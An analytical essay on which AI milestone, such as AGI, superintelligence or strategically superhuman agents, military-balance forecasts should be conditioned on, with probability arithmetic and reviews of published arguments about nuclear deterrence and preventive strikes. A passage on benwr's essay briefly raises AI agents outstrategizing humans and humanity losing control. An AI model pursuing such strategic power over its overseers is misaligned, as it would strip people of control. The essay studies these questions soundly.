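# Which AI milestone should forecasts of the military balance be conditioned on?

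## What it means to tie a military forecast to an AI milestone

The military balance between great powers is their relative ability to win or deter a war against each other. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change that balance usually have two parts. The first is an AI milestone, a defined level of AI capability whose arrival date can be forecast. The second is a lag, the time from that milestone to a stated military outcome. Together they form a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of one event given that another has happened, or has happened by a stated date. Writers on AI and war use several milestones, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work; superintelligence; the automation of AI research; and capabilities as narrow as breaking into computer networks without human help.

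Two imaginary forecasters both expect AGI in 2032 and superintelligence in 2034. One ties her military forecast to superintelligence. She thinks a state that has it will invent and field new weapons faster than any rival can respond, and she allows a year for this, so she expects the military balance to shift in 2035. The other ties his forecast to AGI. He thinks military strength depends on how widely a country's firms and armed forces use AI, and he allows thirty years for that use to spread, so he expects the shift in 2062. Their military forecasts are 27 years apart even though they agree about AI progress.

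Published work disagrees about how soon an AI milestone would change the military balance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and compare a state that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* expects AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity, computing and the internet did, and foresees no rapid change in the world order when AGI arrives. The disagreement remains even when sources use the same milestone. In the game-theoretic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the state that first attains AGI dominates its rival in every domain, provided the AGI serves that state's ends. This model implies almost no lag after AGI, whereas the essay implies a lag of decades.

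### The candidate milestones

Six milestones come up often enough to need fixed meanings.

| Milestone | Meaning | What a system could pass this and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI that matches humans across most cognitive work | Automated AI research |
| Superintelligence | AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strategically superhuman agent, if it has no means of acting on the world |
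| Automated coder | AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project | Automated AI research |
| Automated AI research | AI that does all the work of AI research, including choosing what to investigate, without human researchers | Strategically superhuman agent |
| Strategically superhuman agent | An AI agent better than the best human groups at taking strategic action in the real world | AGI, on strict definitions |
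| Autonomous cyber operation | An intrusion into computer networks that AI carries out from start to finish with little or no human direction | All of the above |

AGI is the loosest of these terms. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require an AI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. An AI could meet the CNAS definition years before it met theirs. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) use the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that this definition describes the state of the world rather than a machine. Whether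 an AI outperforms a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients.

By contrast, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from current systems to superintelligence, because people have made revolutionary military claims about the whole range. This broad definition suits his sceptical argument, which he wants to hold at every level of capability, but it would not help forecasters date anything.

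The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. Hendrycks and colleagues mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument but defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human capabilities across all strategically important domains, which drops "vastly" and is considerably narrower. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also mentions transformative AI, meaning AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. If a forecast starts from transformative AI, much of the lag has already passed, because the economy must change before the milestone counts as reached.

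Under the definitions in the table, AI projects could reach the milestones in different orders, and reaching one, even superintelligence, does not guarantee the rest. *AGI is not a milestone* allows that AGI might arrive while AI is still far from recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which builds better AI again), or the other way round. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the essay that proposed strategically superhuman agents, considers an AI that improves itself very quickly but stays poor at strategy, because such fast research would leave almost no time to learn from live dealings with people. The essay calls this implausible but possible in principle. Strategic ability in the essay's sense also depends on circumstances, so even a superintelligence that planned brilliantly would not qualify if it had no money, staff or network connection.

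### What might shift

The military outcome in these forecasts is as loosely defined as the AI milestone. "A shift in the military balance" can refer to at least three outcomes, and the lag between the milestone and the shift is meaningless until the forecaster specifies which one she means.

The mildest military advantage is an edge in one domain. A state might get much better at penetrating foreign networks than its rival is at defending its own. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) separates this kind of edge from the question strategists care about more, which is whether cyber capabilities have changed the overall balance between states. Many analysts regard the effects of cyber attacks so far as small and reversible, though the paper adds that this view may undervalue the steady collection of secrets. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict when AI will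 dominate cyber operations, yet generals on both sides might still expect the same result from a war.

AI could also change the odds in a regional war. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. Such conflicts stay conventional, and the side with the stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. An AI-equipped power could therefore win proxy wars, or get its way in the South China Sea, while every nuclear arsenal remained intact. They argue that if the United States lost the AGI race, it would no longer be able to police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more extreme version, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state projects power widely and subdues adversaries without upsetting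 nuclear deterrence.

A decisive military advantage is one large enough to defeat or coerce a rival great power despite its nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for it. The gain in military capability has to be extremely rapid or discontinuous, since rivals would match a gradual one with projects of their own. It also has to undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Some definitions are stricter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for example, describes a leading superpower that can neutralise any adversary quickly and with little or no loss to itself.

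### Second-strike capability

The retaliation condition separates decisive advantage from a crushing conventional lead. A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The United States protects its own by spreading warheads across land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, so an attacker who destroys one group still faces the others. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a counterforce attack as a nuclear strike meant to cripple the enemy's nuclear capabilities. If the attack works completely, the enemy cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

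Fearon uses North Korea to show how much second-strike capability is worth. By his figures, the country has less than half the population of South Korea, 7 percent of that of the United States and 2 percent of that of China, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a great-power ally. Now its arsenal makes it fairly safe from invasion, and a richer or better-armed opponent gains little from further wealth. Nuclear states can still fight each other, but Fearon compares their conflicts to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, rather than a wrestling match that the stronger side wins.

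A small piece of algebra in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how demanding the attacker's problem is. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can fire, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, I the cost of mounting the strike, and V the value of winning. A strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize must be worth at least

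V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D, the damage from retaliation, is 100 and I is 1 (in arbitrary units), the prize must be worth 102 to justify an attack with a 50 percent chance of success (π). At 90 percent it must be worth about 12, and at 99 percent about 2. An AI that makes submarines easier to find could matter a great deal in a naval war and still leave π far too low for a rational government to risk its cities.

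Several writers think the main question about AI and war is whether AI can undermine nuclear deterrence. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, both affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment, told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview that this matters most for global security, more than any boost AI gives to economies or conventional forces. Horowitz (2026) adds that deterrence also affects how states adopt AI. The more confident nuclear states are in their second strike, the less likely they seem to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

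### The arithmetic

With a milestone and an outcome in hand, the basic relation is simple:

outcome date = milestone date + lag

The lag can be negative, if the outcome comes first. Since nobody knows either quantity, a forecaster should work with probabilities:

P(outcome by t) = Σₛ P(milestone at s) × P(outcome by t | milestone at s)

The probability of the outcome by year t is a sum over every year s in which the milestone might arrive. Each term is the probability that the milestone arrives in year s, multiplied by the probability of the outcome by year t if it does. The sum has to include years later than t, because the outcome might come before the milestone (a negative lag), and a term for the milestone never arriving.

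People often add a typical lag to a typical milestone date instead of summing over the possible dates and lags, which can give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2060. Whichever date it arrives, the lag before the outcome has a 60 percent chance of being 2 years and a 40 percent chance of being 30. Adding the median lag of 2 years to the median milestone date of 2030 gives 2032. But the outcome arrives in 2032 only if the milestone arrives in 2030 and the lag is 2 years, and the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. The median date of the outcome is 2060.

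The lag may also depend on when the milestone arrives. If it arrives early, armed forces may have no plans, budgets or factories for using AI, so the lag could be longer than if it arrives late. The second factor in the sum therefore depends on s.

The equation doesn't favour any milestone. A forecaster with consistent beliefs gets the same date from any of them, because the lag changes with the milestone. The man with the 2062 forecast could start from superintelligence in 2034 instead of AGI in 2032, and his lag would shrink from 30 years to 28. Errors arise when someone takes a lag that another person estimated for one milestone and applies it to a different one. If the man with the 2062 forecast still started from AGI in 2032 but used the other forecaster's one-year lag, his date would move to 2033 with no new evidence about AI or war.

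### What makes a milestone a good one

If any milestone will do in principle, the practical reason to prefer one is that it makes the lag easy to estimate and the forecast easy to update. These two aims give four tests for choosing a milestone.

The milestone should lie on the causal path to the outcome being forecast. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of an AI that is worse than humans at physically solving a Rubik's Cube. Under a strict definition of AGI that requires every human skill, this AI would not qualify, but the failure has no strategic importance because an AI with enough money or persuasive skill can get a person to solve the cube. A milestone that requires irrelevant skills can therefore be reached long after the event it is supposed to predict.

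*Once its date is known, the dates of other milestones should add little.* Statisticians say that such a variable "screens off" the others. For a milestone M and any rival milestone M′, the condition is

P(outcome by t | M at s, M′ at s′) ≈ P(outcome by t | M at s)

Suppose a decisive advantage requires superintelligence. A forecaster who learned that AI research became fully automated in 2030 would still badly want to know whether superintelligence followed in 2031 or in 2045, so automated AI research would not screen off superintelligence.

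*The milestone should leave a narrow range of possible lags before the outcome.* Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a "transparent ocean", in which sensors and AI reveal the position of nuclear submarines. For a rival that keeps its surviving warheads at sea, the lag between that capability and a serious threat to its deterrent might be short, perhaps months or a few years. If the milestone is AGI, anyone who takes both sides of the literature seriously has to consider lags from zero to several decades. A milestone closer to the outcome tends to narrow that range, but its date also becomes about as hard to forecast as the outcome's. If the two were identical, the lag would be zero and the milestone would be no use for forecasting.

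*The milestone's arrival should be observable.* *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. CNAS likewise warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't easily be counted, unlike planes or missiles. If forecasters can't tell whether a milestone has been reached, they can't update on it or score the forecasts conditioned on it.

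A milestone can meet one criterion well and another poorly. The automated coder is fairly observable, at least from inside an AI company, which would probably notice if it no longer needed any human programmers. But automating programming is only distantly connected to fighting a war.

### Several routes to one outcome

A state might reach the same outcome by several routes, not only through the single milestone considered so far. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists these as open questions: which weapons and capabilities would be decisive, what level of intelligence they require, and whether a state could gain its advantage without violence, through extreme persuasion or economic strength. It also suggests that a project might be safer aiming for one specific strategic capability than for superintelligence.

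When several routes lead to one outcome, the outcome happens on the date of the earliest route to succeed:

outcome date = min(route 1, route 2, …, route n)

Having several routes to a decisive advantage can make one more likely by any given year than any single route suggests. Suppose a cyber attack that disables the rival's launch systems and a missile defence that stops whatever it launches each have a 30 percent chance of succeeding by 2040 (an invented number). If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. If both depend on the same breakthrough, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance remains 30 percent. Someone who agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation at once should expect the routes to be closely linked, so that having several raises the overall chance by less.

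A single route, by contrast, is open only when every step in it is possible. A state that plans to disarm its rival by destroying every warhead must be able to destroy the warheads on submarines, on mobile launchers and everywhere else. If three such steps are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of becoming possible, the chance that all three do is 12.5 percent. A list of dangerous capabilities can therefore lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the risk if it doesn't specify whether the items are alternatives or parts of one plan.

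Some routes to a military advantage may also bypass well-known milestones such as AGI. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* raises the possibility that ubiquitous sensors, AI that processes intelligence data and conventional precision weapons could together put mobile nuclear forces at risk. None of this requires AGI under any strict definition. If this combination made it possible to disarm a great power before AGI arrived, the lag measured from AGI would be negative, and a forecaster who had allowed only for delays after AGI would have assigned the actual outcome zero probability.

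## Arguments that AGI or superintelligence is the threshold

The best-known arguments about AI and the military balance place the threshold at a general milestone, either AGI or superintelligence. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues in unusual detail that the threshold is superintelligence. He expects a state with superintelligence to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, build weapons its rivals can't defend against, and use them to strip a rival of its nuclear deterrent. Success at one of these steps would not guarantee success at the next.

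### From faster research to a disarming strike

Aschenbrenner starts by imagining billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, working on military technology day and night. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons.

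He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times the defender's numbers against prepared positions, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes this outcome to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, early stealth and night sights, and concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

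A little arithmetic shows what this conversion requires. Suppose superintelligence multiplies the speed of military research by k, and the leading state has it L years before its rival. When the rival gets its own, the leader is ahead by

gap = (k − 1) × L

years of ordinary progress. A century of progress in a decade means k = 10. A three-year lead then produces a gap of 27 years, which is in the Gulf War range, but a one-year lead produces a gap of only 9. For one year to be worth 20, research would have to run 21 times as fast as it does today.

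The formula also counts designs, whereas the coalition in 1991 had weapons in service and crews trained to use them. If building the weapons and training the crews takes longer than L, the rival will have its own superintelligence before the leader can field its new weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that industry would speed up too. Once robots can do physical work, factories could build robots that build more factories, and the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. He pictures millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

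Hendrycks and colleagues make a more cautious version of the argument, writing that AI *may* produce a "superweapon". Not every superweapon would take a state beyond the subnuclear dominance described earlier. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure, for example, would leave its missiles and submarines in place. A state would need something more to reach what they call a "strategic monopoly", with rivals at its mercy, such as the ability to locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops all retaliation. A superintelligence might produce the cyberweapon years before it could find the submarines, if it ever could.

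Aschenbrenner thinks a state with superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they fired. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, and swarms of mouse-sized drones would cross borders undetected and sabotage launchers. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. To show what missile defence can already do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. That rate is excellent against conventional explosives, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1 percent that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions.

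His essay implies lags of roughly zero to ten years from the same milestone, depending on the route to an advantage. He expects armed forces without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", and the leader's economy to dwarf its rivals' within a decade at most. But if AI improves very quickly, he thinks a lead of months might be enough, because the first superintelligences could disable a rival's forces by hacking before anyone had deployed such systems widely.

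### What the definition leaves out

To show how dangerous a race for superintelligence would be, Katzke and Futerman accept the premise that it would bring a decisive military advantage. They give two conditions for such an advantage, a rapid jump in military capability and the ability to defeat nuclear retaliation, and assume without argument that superintelligence would meet both.

Katzke and Futerman chose superintelligence because it offers the clearest case. A state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through the economy, even if another state built it first, and several narrow superhuman systems might bring similar economic gains without AGI. In either case, rivals could keep up by adopting the technology themselves. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a leader could gradually build an insurmountable lead, because the losing states would foresee the result and intervene, and the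 benefits would spread to other countries long before the lead became decisive.

Neither condition follows from the definition of superintelligence, which specifies a level of ability but not how suddenly AI reaches it or how far behind the rival is. Two states could approach superintelligence over ten years and reach it a month apart, and neither would gain a sudden, large lead. The retaliation condition depends on physics and on how the rival bases its weapons. Even a superintelligence might be unable to sink a quiet submarine if no available sensor could track it well enough.

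A proponent could reply that the conditions follow in practice. A system that good at research would improve itself quickly, and a billion brilliant scientists would find a way past any particular defence. This may be right, but these are causal claims, each with its own probability. The claim about speed, for instance, depends on how fast automated research leads to superintelligence, which modellers dispute. A forecaster should keep the two apart:

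P(advantage | superintelligence) = P(jump | superintelligence) × P(retaliation defeated | superintelligence and jump)

Even if superintelligence is certain, someone who gives the jump a 50 percent chance, and defeating retaliation a 20 percent chance if the jump happens, should put the probability of a decisive advantage at 10 percent. Treating the milestone as sufficient assumes that both probabilities are 100 percent.

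The size of the lead may matter more than the level of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues attach their most dramatic claims to a state with *sole* possession of superintelligence, and Pimpale, who renewed the nuclear argument in June 2026, sees the danger in a large gap between rivals' AI. If they are right, a forecast needs to estimate when the rival will reach the milestone as well as when the leader will. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect no substantial gap between the major powers at important AI milestones. They note that China has built competitive models such as DeepSeek's despite American export controls. On their view, superintelligence could arrive without ever giving one power a decisive advantage. Even Aschenbrenner thinks the American lead is fragile. He expects Western companies to stay well ahead in algorithms only if they stop China from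 stealing them, and in 2024 he thought their security was so weak that theft would be trivial.

### One milestone with two lags

The case for AGI as the threshold is more modest. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND presented it to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony based on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He defines AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Two of his five problems directly concern the military balance.

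One is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that the enemy couldn't strike back in cyberspace after a first strike. He thinks such a weapon could disrupt the military balance in key theatres. The enemy might still have its nuclear arsenal, so the example falls short of a decisive military advantage as Katzke and Futerman define it.

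The other problem is a slow, systemic shift. As armed forces adopt AGI at scale, it could tip contests such as hiding versus finding, precision versus mass, and centralised versus decentralised command. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, in which the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. Writers who compare AI to electricity make a similar argument about whole economies.

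A wonder weapon and a systemic shift would both follow AGI, but after very different lags. If the wonder weapon is software, it might be ready within months of AGI. A systemic shift has to wait for procurement, training and reorganisation across an entire military. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the Kreps volume, doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he allows more than a few years after it arrives for wide integration into major economies, militaries and leaders' decision-making. The winner may also differ, because a wonder weapon favours its inventor, whereas a systemic shift favours the best adopter, which could be the state that reached AGI second. Mueller thinks China might deliberately let the Americans reach AGI first and then aim to make better use of it.

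A single average lag would hide this difference. Suppose a forecaster gives a wonder weapon a 20 percent chance of arriving one year after AGI, and otherwise expects a systemic shift after 15 years. Her average lag is 12.2 years, which is not the lag she expects from either mechanism. She would do better to publish two forecasts, especially since a cyber strike in one theatre and a general change in the balance are different outcomes.

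It is also unclear whether the wonder weapon depends on AGI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* ties much the same weapon, one that overrides cyber defences and disables enemy command systems, to superintelligence instead. Mitre doesn't explain why an AI would have to be general to provide it. If a specialised hacking system would be enough, AGI is the wrong milestone for this half of his argument.

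Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS argues that to turn AGI into power, a state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than other ways of doing them. Stokes thinks this might sometimes not work at all. An AGI that cost more to run than the intelligence analysts it replaced would meet the AGI threshold but change very little. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* likewise expects strategic surprise from AGI only if its military applications are visible and armed forces have integrated them. Both objections imply a longer lag between AGI and its military effects, but neither denies that AGI matters. They also make it hard to reuse another forecast's estimate of the lag, because the cost of running AGI when it first appears is unknown.

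### What intelligence can't do in a war

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, questions how much even a perfect intelligence could achieve in war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he notes that adversaries in war learn to be unpredictable. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. If a general chooses between two roads by flipping a coin, even the cleverest enemy can't predict the choice. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had realised sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the German army. An AGI might identify the best gamble available, but the outcome would still depend partly on chance.

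Weisiger makes a similar point about firepower. Modern armies disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time, so attackers who mass their forces get destroyed. An AGI could find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but those losses could still be heavy. Faster decisions would help, but in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting, and he expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target. The rate at which factories replace lost equipment would then limit what AGI could do. He adds that many of the benefits of speed would be available well before AGI, so part of the effect that forecasters attribute to AGI may come before it.

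How much of this applies to superintelligence depends on whether the new weapons are somewhat better or overwhelmingly better. Unpredictability protects a defender only if at least one of the available options works. Iraqi commanders in 1991 could have chosen their tactics at random, and the coalition's tanks would still have seen theirs first at night. Weisiger's argument that mixed strategies limit what better decisions can achieve therefore applies to fairly equal forces, whereas Aschenbrenner predicts very unequal ones. The supply problem is harder for Aschenbrenner to answer. His robot factories would solve it if they arrived quickly, but if they took a decade to build, the lag would include that decade.

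The two writers also disagree about nuclear weapons. Weisiger thinks a disarming strike would be irrational as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence would reverse both conditions.

James Fearon's chapter in the Kreps volume gives reasons to think it wouldn't. A state that feared for its submarines could move them into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of antisubmarine forces. A state that feared missile defence could deliver warheads by other means. Fearon points to the tonnage of illegal drugs smuggled across borders, and to Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing partly out of concern about American missile defences. Decoys are cheap and give the attacker more targets to hit. A cyber attack on command systems would probably work only for a while,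 so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before it wore off.

Fearon also argues that the attacker couldn't know its chances of success. A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it realistically. In the earlier break-even formula, the prize needed to justify a first strike is several times larger at a 90 percent chance of success than at 99 percent. If he is right, a government couldn't reliably tell which of those two probabilities it faced, even with an AGI's advice.

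This is a strong argument against a confident, premeditated strike, but a weaker one against a strike by a leader who expects to be attacked anyway and thinks the odds are better than if they wait. Fearon thinks the greater risk would come from mutual fear in a crisis. He also admits that AGI could weaken deterrence while states adjust, and that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of those in charge of nuclear weapons. For most of his countermeasures, the outcome depends on how long the attacker needs to get from the milestone to a usable strike, and how long the defender needs to get from the first warning to a restored deterrent, though the defender can start long before the milestone.

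### A view from the Chinese military

Whether the defender starts early depends on what its leaders believe about AGI. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system.

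Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They think enthusiasts exaggerated the promise of cyberweapons, but they consider AGI different, mainly because it would speed up science and technology. Hendrycks and colleagues fear superintelligence for the same reason. Rong and Hu also predict that AGI would favour the attacker so strongly that the best defence would be to strike first, and they end by urging readers to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI.

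Rong and Hu are less sure that AGI could serve as the ultimate deterrent. Nobody has practical experience with it, so each side may easily overestimate the other. Rong and Hu also expect much of the deterrent effect to disappear if commanders keep the authority to fire the weapons, but if commanders give that authority to AGI, machines will decide who lives and dies.

The article shows that two senior military scholars took the threshold argument seriously, but not that it is Chinese policy. Its English translator found no visible follow-up. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. The government's AI+ Action Plan of August 2025 set adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, which fit a strategy of systemic change better than a race for a wonder weapon. Neither the article nor the plan estimates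 the time from AGI to a military outcome.

### Effects that precede the milestone

If superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, any attack to prevent it would have to come before it arrives, as Katzke and Futerman conclude. The more decisive a government expects the milestone to be, the stronger its reason to act before then. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state hoping to keep the war limited might use cyber attacks, conventional strikes or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a game-theoretic version of the argument, in which a lagging state has little reason to attack if AI's benefits come gradually, but must choose between striking and permanent inferiority if they come abruptly.

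Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race. The leader might hide its progress, which they think unlikely given how much power, hardware and staff such a project needs. Or the rivals might expect to win, which would require a dangerously close contest. Secrecy could even make war more likely, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack.

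There is a little evidence for this. Katzke and Futerman cite a wargame about an AI race in which the losing states regularly went to war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But the United States didn't attack, and China got the bomb. The episode shows that a government can fear a rival's milestone and plan to prevent it without attacking.

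Sabotage of a rival's AI project is easier to imagine than open war over it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyber attacks to strikes on data centres. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position. If they are right, superintelligence is already having part of its military effect, years before the milestone, because states are shaping their projects around the threat of attack. The CNAS report recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

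Expectations can also start an arms race. Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to refrain. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival refrains. Restraint is then the better choice if

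10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which holds when p is above one in nine. But suppose a government believed that winning the race alone would be safe and decisive, and put its value at 9 instead of 2. Restraint would then make sense only if p were above one half. A change of belief about the milestone is enough to start the race, even if the technology is exactly where it was the day before.

For this reason Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than how fast AI approaches the AGI threshold or what it can do once it gets there. Those beliefs could easily be wrong. Because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe, a government may have to guess how close its rival is. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Mueller, considers a long period of ambiguity before AGI more dangerous than AGI itself, and argues that a faster, more transparent race might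 be safer. An attack requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence, and Mueller thinks the obvious damage from a great-power war would continue to deter one. He worries more about limited or deniable attacks, which are harder to punish.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient. They are concerned about a race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Resilience can help even if that expectation is mistaken, because a rival has less reason to attack an industry that can survive the attack and keep operating.

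A government that acts in anticipation of a milestone can change both the milestone's date and the lag from the milestone to war. Suppose a government expects its rival to reach superintelligence in 2032 and starts a war by bombing its data centres in 2029. If superintelligence still arrives in 2032, the lag is −3 years. If the bombing delays it until 2036, the lag is −7 years, and if it never arrives, there is no lag to measure. To predict such a war, forecasters should condition on the date when a government comes to believe that its rival is close. That could happen years before the milestone, or because of a false alarm.

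## Arguments that particular capabilities matter first

AGI and superintelligence cover many abilities, and the outcome of a war might depend on only a few of them. If so, AI could upset the military balance while it still failed at some tasks that strict definitions of AGI include, and forecasters who were waiting for AGI would predict the change too late.

### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay by benwr, who posts on the forum LessWrong, proposes watching for strategically superhuman agents, which outdo the best human groups at strategic action. Benwr was worried about humanity losing control to AI rather than about one state defeating another, but much of the argument also applies to war.

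On this view, the abilities that matter are those of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include making accurate predictions, especially about what people and groups will do; social skills such as persuasion, delegation and coalition building; and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting to events.

AGI is a poor marker for these abilities because strict definitions also require irrelevant skills, like the Rubik's Cube solving mentioned earlier. Some of those skills may be harder for AI to acquire than strategy, so the strategic milestone could come well before AGI. It could also come after AGI, because benwr's standard is beating the best *groups* of humans, and an AI that beat the best individual human at everything might still lose to a good general staff.

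Self-improvement is an unreliable marker too, since an AI that rapidly improved its own design might neither aim for strategic skill nor get enough practice with people to acquire it. *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Lee, 2024) likewise suggests that engineering skill could come before strategic skill. Engineering skill alone might be enough in a war between states, since human generals could supply the strategy while AI designed their weapons. Seth Herd replied to Lee that AI would soon outpace people in every domain, in which case the order would matter only briefly.

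One objection in the comments on benwr's essay was that people will have AI tools too. As those tools improve, so will the best human groups, and the bar for "superhuman" might rise forever, however powerful AI became. The reply was that human strategic capacity has always changed. Crowdfunding, for example, allowed new kinds of coordination. Benwr accepted that people might in principle stay ahead, but doubted it, because AI agents could use most of the same aids, except for brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement.

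This objection is stronger in a military forecast. An American AI agent that could outplan today's Chinese general staff would give the United States little advantage if that staff had a nearly equal agent by the time the two sides fought. A forecaster would need to estimate the gap between two human-AI teams, which can't be derived from the date when one agent surpasses unaided humans.

The other objection came from a commenter who had written *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, a post about AI for strategic thinking. The commenter argued that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money would achieve very little, and that early strategic AI would have only a limited advantage over people using other AI systems. In reply, benwr pointed out that the definition requires resources as well as reasoning, so the agent on the laptop doesn't qualify. The commenter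 agreed that such a system with $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

The reply saves the definition, but it makes the milestone depend partly on what people give the AI. A defence ministry already has money, staff and weapons, so a strategic reasoner could cross the threshold when a government let it direct them, even if its abilities had not changed for years. The milestone is also hard to observe or score because, as benwr admits, the term is as vague as the ones it would replace.

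### Gradual, abrupt and spiky progress

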